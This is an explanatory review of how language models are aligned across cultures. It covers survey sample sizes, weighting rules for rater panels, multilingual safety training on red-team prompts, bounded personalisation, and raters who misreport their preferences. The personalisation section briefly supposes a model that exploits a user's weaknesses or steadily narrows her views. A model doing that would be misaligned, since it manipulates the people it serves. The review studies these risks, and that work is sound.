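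Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. Using the local language hardly helped. Telling the model where the user lived, which is closest to what a chatbot might know, helped only slightly. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.261 on average but ended up only 0.073 closer to people's, because much of the movement was in the wrong direction or went too far. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and smaller on democracy and trust in institutions. Gemini's figures exclude the fifth of questions it didn't clearly answer.

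A model can earn a positive score and still exaggerate a cultural trait. Suppose 40% of bereaved people in a country would want a religious reply, and a model gives one 10% of the time. When a developer adds the country to the prompt, the figure rises to 65%. The distance falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so the score improves, but the model now gives religious replies too often instead of too rarely. Researchers need to check the direction of the remaining error as well as its size.

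Wu and Bodhwani add that the improvement should persist when the prompt is reworded, and that the model's answers for different groups should be much the same on questions where the groups barely differ. A model that gives clearly different answers there is stereotyping. Researchers should also report how many people each group's figures are based on, because a small sample can make an accurate model look wrong.

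Accurate totals on new questions are useful evidence, but they don't show that a model correctly represents which people hold which views. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) had a model answer surveys as many invented characters, then weighted a small selection so that their combined answers matched a real population's. On held-out American survey questions, the typical error was no more than about 12 percentage points per option. In tests on the WVS, a sufficiently varied set of characters could predict a country's answers better, on average, than characters written for that country, though local characters helped on questions where cultures differ most. The characters need not correspond to any real group, so the totals could match even with the kind of reversal in Wu and Bodhwani's example.

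Researchers have not surveyed people about what they would want a chatbot to tell them after a death. To find out, they would have to ask people in the country concerned to rate replies from several versions of a model, in their own language and without being told which version produced each reply. They would also have to report devout and secular people's ratings separately, since a version that most people liked could still be wrong for either group.

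## What is given up to represent more cultural views?

A developer with a fixed budget who consults more cultures learns less about each one. More money would solve that problem, but someone would still have to decide how much each group counts, which local norms a model should refuse to follow, how far it should adapt to each user, and what to do about raters who exaggerate.

### More countries, fewer people from each

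PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 each. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of the sample who gave a particular answer. When opinion is evenly split, the margin is 22 percentage points either way with 20 people and 3 points with 1,000. Suppose 12 of 20 Greeks prefer the religious reply to the grieving user. The share among all Greeks could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%, so the developer can't tell which reply is more popular. Asking 1,000 people in every country would take 75,000 participants.

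Most countries in PRISM have fewer than 20 people, because the British and American samples are so large. Kirk and colleagues note that one or two birth countries dominate most regions outside Europe, so a regional average may largely describe one country. The groups are even smaller in follow-up studies. For *PRISM-X* (2026), which tested personalised training, 530 participants returned, including 114 born in Britain, 109 in the United States, 47 in South Africa and seven in Greece. The formula is unreliable for seven people. If four of them prefer the religious reply, an exact calculation gives a range of 18% to 90%.

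Comparisons between countries are even less certain. The difference between two groups of 20 has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. With 75 countries, there are 2,775 pairs to compare, so testing every pair at the standard 5% level would produce about 140 false differences even if opinion were identical everywhere.

Statisticians can reduce these errors by pulling each small group's result towards the overall average. Suppose 80% of the 20 Greeks prefer the religious reply, the worldwide figure is 50%, and countries typically differ from it by about 10 points. A reasonable estimate for Greece is then roughly 65%. With 1,000 Greeks, it would be just over 79%. This method makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it also makes a small group with unusual views look more like everyone else, even though the developer recruited the group to capture those differences.

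The best argument for small, varied panels is that they find problems. If one person in ten in a country would find a reply insulting, a random group of 20 people from that country has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and that person's explanation may be enough to fix the reply. But a developer who needs to set a national default should ask far more people, even if that means covering fewer countries at first.

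### One person, one country or one user

Suppose a company must choose one default chatbot reply for India, with about 1.46 billion people, and Italy, with about 59 million. Suppose also that 46% of Indians and 75% of Italians prefer the secular reply, that a tenth of Indians and half of Italians use the chatbot, and that users in each country have the same preferences as the population as a whole.

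| Equal weight for each | India's weight | Italy's weight | Share preferring the secular reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 96% | 4% | 47% |
| Country | 50% | 50% | 60.5% |
| User | 83% | 17% | 51% |

The religious reply wins if every person counts equally, and the secular reply wins under the other two rules.

The country rule gives one Italian as much influence as 25 Indians, so counting people equally has an obvious appeal. But a small country could then hardly affect the result. If every Italian came to prefer the secular reply, that reply's overall share would rise by only one percentage point. The country rule gives small nations more influence, but it does nothing for minorities without a state of their own. India's roughly 200 million Muslims, more than three times the number of Italians, would have no separate vote.

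Weighting communities by their number of users gives influence to the people who will read the replies. But González Barman and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's users are disproportionately young and well educated, that the price of its better models excludes some people, and that only certain users give feedback. The rule can also reinforce itself, because a chatbot that serves a community badly will lose users there, and the community will then count for less in the next round.

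All three rules treat the panel as a way of counting preferences. González Barman and colleagues also want it to catch errors, which may justify giving marginalised groups more than their proportional share. They cite primatology, where researchers overlooked how females shape social hierarchies until more women entered the field. They suggest slightly over-representing such groups and measuring whether a model's replies change.

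The weighting rule also affects how many people a developer needs to recruit. If it recruits 500 people from each country and weights them by population, its combined estimate is only about as precise as one from a random sample of 540 people. If it recruits 1,000 people in proportion to population, it gets about 39 Italians, too few to learn much about Italy.

### Local norms and a common floor

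Cultures disagree about what counts as harmful, so a model that adapts to local norms might become less safe. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training a model on one culture's concerns weakens its protection against harms that people recognise everywhere.

Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 harmful prompts for the Aya Red-teaming collection. They labelled each harm as global, if people everywhere would recognise it, or local, if understanding it takes knowledge of a culture or its history. In one local prompt, a Filipino speaker asked why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an Indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out. About a third of the prompts were local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

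The researchers took 100 prompts per language and had a model write variations on them. Two models answered each one, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The researchers then trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the winning answers and afterward applied direct preference optimization (DPO). Safety examples made up 15% of the data. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the replies harmful across six languages.

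| Safety examples used | Harmful replies to local prompts | Harmful replies to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms alone gave the best protection against both kinds of harm. The model trained on both kinds beat the original in 71% of comparisons on ordinary requests, so general quality didn't suffer either. The result fits Ali and colleagues' claim that including more perspectives can improve safety.

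GPT-4 probably missed a lot of harm, though. Native speakers who checked a sample of replies from the model trained on both kinds judged 30.5% harmful, compared with GPT-4's 14.4%. In French, harmful replies to local prompts became more common after training, even though harmful replies fell overall. GPT-4 also chose the winning answers, so the experiment applied one model's standard for harm to local subjects and didn't test what happens when communities set different standards.

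Later work gives more reason for caution. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which creates safety examples in 60 languages, reports smaller benefits for languages with very little data, and even smaller ones for culture-specific harms. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds only a weak connection between models' internal representations of harmful prompts in such languages and their representations of harm in English. That evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model that recognises a harm in one language may not recognise it in another.

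Researchers also need better tests. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asia, multilingual safety tests consist mostly of translated English prompts. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) measures cultural sensitivity separately, using 100 scenarios per country, each with a sensitive detail inside an ordinary task. A request to plan an office dinner might include a dish that some guests' religion forbids. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes another test that draws on regional regulations in 14 languages. Such a test is useful to a company that must obey those regulations, but if a country banned criticism of its government, the test could count honest criticism as harm.

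The Badjao prompt shows why a model might need a set of minimum rights that no local majority can override. If a panel approved a reply that defended excluding an Indigenous people from school, the people affected might be too few to outvote the rest, or might not be on the panel. González Barman and colleagues propose starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because many countries have already accepted it, at least formally. It includes a right to education, so a developer could reject the reply even if the panel approved it.

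González Barman and colleagues don't want developers to set the minimum standards alone. Engineers in Silicon Valley can try to imagine other people's perspectives, but their shared experience limits what occurs to them. For example, the list of protected characteristics in OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's raters included veteran status and genetic information but not caste. González Barman and colleagues would have a diverse panel write the rules and review disputed ratings, including cases where a rater seems to have broken a rule but may hold a value nobody had considered.

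Even with such a panel, people interpret the Declaration differently. It protects both religion and free expression but doesn't settle whether a chatbot should tell a joke about a saint. A narrow set of minimum rules is therefore easier to defend than a broad one. Most people would accept a rule that a chatbot must not defend keeping children out of school, but a company that cited human rights to decide how a chatbot should console a widow would be imposing its own taste.

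### One model for everyone or one for each user

Personalisation seems to avoid many of these conflicts, since a devout user and a secular one could each get the reply they prefer. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on combined preferences serves an average user who may not exist. Someone who differs from the majority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for her on all three. Gârbacea believes personalisation can help such people without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a test of personalised language tasks.

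Aggregation can also narrow people's views. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models was followed by a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. If millions of people write with the same cautious model, their writing may become more cautious too.

But a model that adapts to each person can narrow that person's views in a different way. Suppose a user often asks about immigration, and the model at first gives equal space to two opposing arguments. If it learns from her reactions and multiplies the odds of her favourite argument by 1.5 each week, that argument will take up 88% of the space after five weeks and 98% after ten. She may be pleased with every answer and never notice that the other argument has almost disappeared. Gârbacea also warns that a model could exploit what it knows about a user's weaknesses, or make her so comfortable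 with her current values that she never reconsiders them. These arguments describe what could happen and don't measure how often it does.

Users also give up some privacy. A profile showing that a user likes to receive prayers reveals her probable religion, which could put her in danger if her government persecutes that faith. Even preferences about style can help a system infer someone's politics or health.

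Gârbacea's answer is bounded personalisation, which sorts a model's behaviour into three categories:

- **Free to vary:** tone, length, format and technical level.
- **Variable with safeguards:** sensitive subjects, questions of value and emotionally charged conversations.
- **The same for everyone:** facts, safety-critical information and protection against harm to other people.

Users could see, correct and delete what the system had learned about them. A developer could also require some variety, for example by reserving a quarter of the space for the argument the user likes less. In the immigration example, that requirement would take effect in the third week.

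Most cultural disagreements fall into the middle category, where the proposal gives developers the least guidance. The grieving user's message is emotionally charged and touches on religion, so a model could adapt to her, but only with safeguards that someone still has to design. Gârbacea suggests that an uncertain model should ask the user, which works well here. The model could ask, "Would you like to talk about faith, or would you rather not?" instead of guessing from her country or her previous chats, though some mourners may not want to answer questions.

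The case for shared behaviour is strongest when a model's replies affect people other than the user. A user may be happy with a model that repeats her false belief about a neighbouring community, but her neighbours have an interest in what it tells her. Personalisation can't settle that conflict, because some people with a stake in the reply aren't in the conversation.

### Raters who exaggerate

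A developer who opens the feedback process to the public hears from people a hiring company would miss. But some of them may realise they can get more of what they want by misreporting their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, presented here with illustrative labels. Reply A contains some practical help and some warmth, while reply B contains more help but no warmth. The first rater values only help and the second only warmth. The developer picks the reply with the higher total value to the two raters.

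| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| First rater's value after exaggerating | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after exaggeration | 0.50 | **0.75** |

The first rater doesn't mind warmth, but she pretends to dislike it by choosing the colder of two equally helpful replies across many comparisons. The training program infers a dislike of warmth without her ever having to state a number. The developer then picks reply B, which raises her benefit from 0.50 to 0.75 and leaves the second rater with no benefit.

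Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, can also be manipulated. A method is **strategyproof** if no rater can ever do better by misreporting, but in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or 1% with 100 raters.

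The proof uses a classic theorem about voting. Without further assumptions, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Everyone else may hate that voter's favourite, and the two options may be nearly worthless to everybody. The proof concerns the worst possible population, so it doesn't show that an honest developer would normally lose 99% of the benefit.

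Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature of a reply and uses the median, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five raters put weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on warmth. If the last rater reports 10 instead, the average rises from 0.48 to 2.34, but the median stays at 0.5. The method is approximately strategyproof if the model can vary each feature independently and each rater has judged a wide enough range of replies.

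The median can also ignore a minority's preferences. If 60% of raters put no weight on religious comfort and 40% put a weight of 1 on it, the median is zero. The proof that the method approaches the best average benefit relies on the median getting close to the average as raters are added, which doesn't happen in a population divided like this. Adding raters also means more work for each one, because one part of the error bound grows with the number of raters and shrinks only with the square root of the comparisons each one makes. Keeping that part constant while doubling the panel takes four times as many comparisons from each person, or eight times as many in total.

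*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two other strategyproof rules. A developer can hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face, or pick a rater at random and follow her preferences. Both rules count only which option a person prefers, so exaggerating is useless, but a mild preference counts as much as a deep religious conviction. With a 60–40 split, a majority vote always favours the larger group, while the random rule follows the smaller group 40% of the time.

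These results show what a well-informed rater could do, but they don't measure how often real raters do it. A developer who removes everyone with extreme answers to prevent exaggeration will also remove sincere people. For example, a rater who rejects every reply that mentions alcohol may be exaggerating, or may object to alcohol on religious grounds.

### Spending a limited budget

Developers increasingly use models to predict people's preferences and pay humans to check only some of the predictions. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied which ones to check. In their method, called WAPA, a model first predicts which of two replies each person would prefer. Three other models make the same prediction, and the program uses their answers to estimate how wrong the first model is likely to be. It then buys the answer with the highest value of

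expected error × the person's weight × (her current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

A person's score is 1 if the model's predictions about her are perfect and falls as they get worse. The developer chooses her weight and the value of ρ. When ρ is 1, only the expected error and her weight matter. Lower values of ρ favour people whom the model predicts badly, and very low values approach the worst-off rule. At ρ = −5, an answer from someone with a score of 0.77 is worth about 1.6 times as much as an equally informative answer from someone with a score of 0.87.

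Ding and colleagues tested the method mainly on invented people with computer-generated preferences. In the African collection, the average score was 81.9% without collecting any answers. Collecting a random 20% of the answers raised it to 85.5%, and using WAPA to choose the 20% raised it to 90.4%. The worst-served tenth gained even more from WAPA, rising from 77.1% to 87.5%.

The researchers also gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the people. With ρ at 1, more than a third of the budget went to this group, whose score rose by 9 to 10 percentage points across the four main collections. The overall average and the score of the worst-served tenth both fell. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced both those losses and the favoured group's gain.

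They then trained models with DPO on the mixture of predicted and purchased answers. With double weight for the chosen group and ρ at −5, buying 20% of the answers achieved 75–86% of the average improvement from having all of them. But in the two collections where the researchers varied the priorities, the choice made little difference after training, changing each score by no more than 0.13 points. The experiment therefore supports buying answers where predictions are poor, but it provides little evidence that favouring a group during data collection produces a model that serves that group better. Thirteen raters ranked some of the replies by how well they suited the invented people, but no real community judged the results.

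WAPA can also miss errors that all the models share. Suppose a widow wants a prayer, but the first model gives a 90% probability that she wants the secular reply. If the other models estimate that probability at 20%, the expected error is 0.65, and her answer is probably worth buying. If they also estimate 90%, the expected error is only 0.09, although the real error is 0.81. Models trained on similar text are most likely to share such errors about communities that rarely appear in that text.

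A developer could guard against this by choosing some comparisons at random. Out of 10,000 comparisons, for example, it could set aside 2,000 and divide them equally among 20 communities. With 100 comparisons each, it could estimate the models' error rate in each community to within about 10 percentage points, then use the other 8,000 where the error rates are highest. Each set of 100 should come from 100 different people, because 100 answers from one person would mostly show how well the models predict that person's answers.
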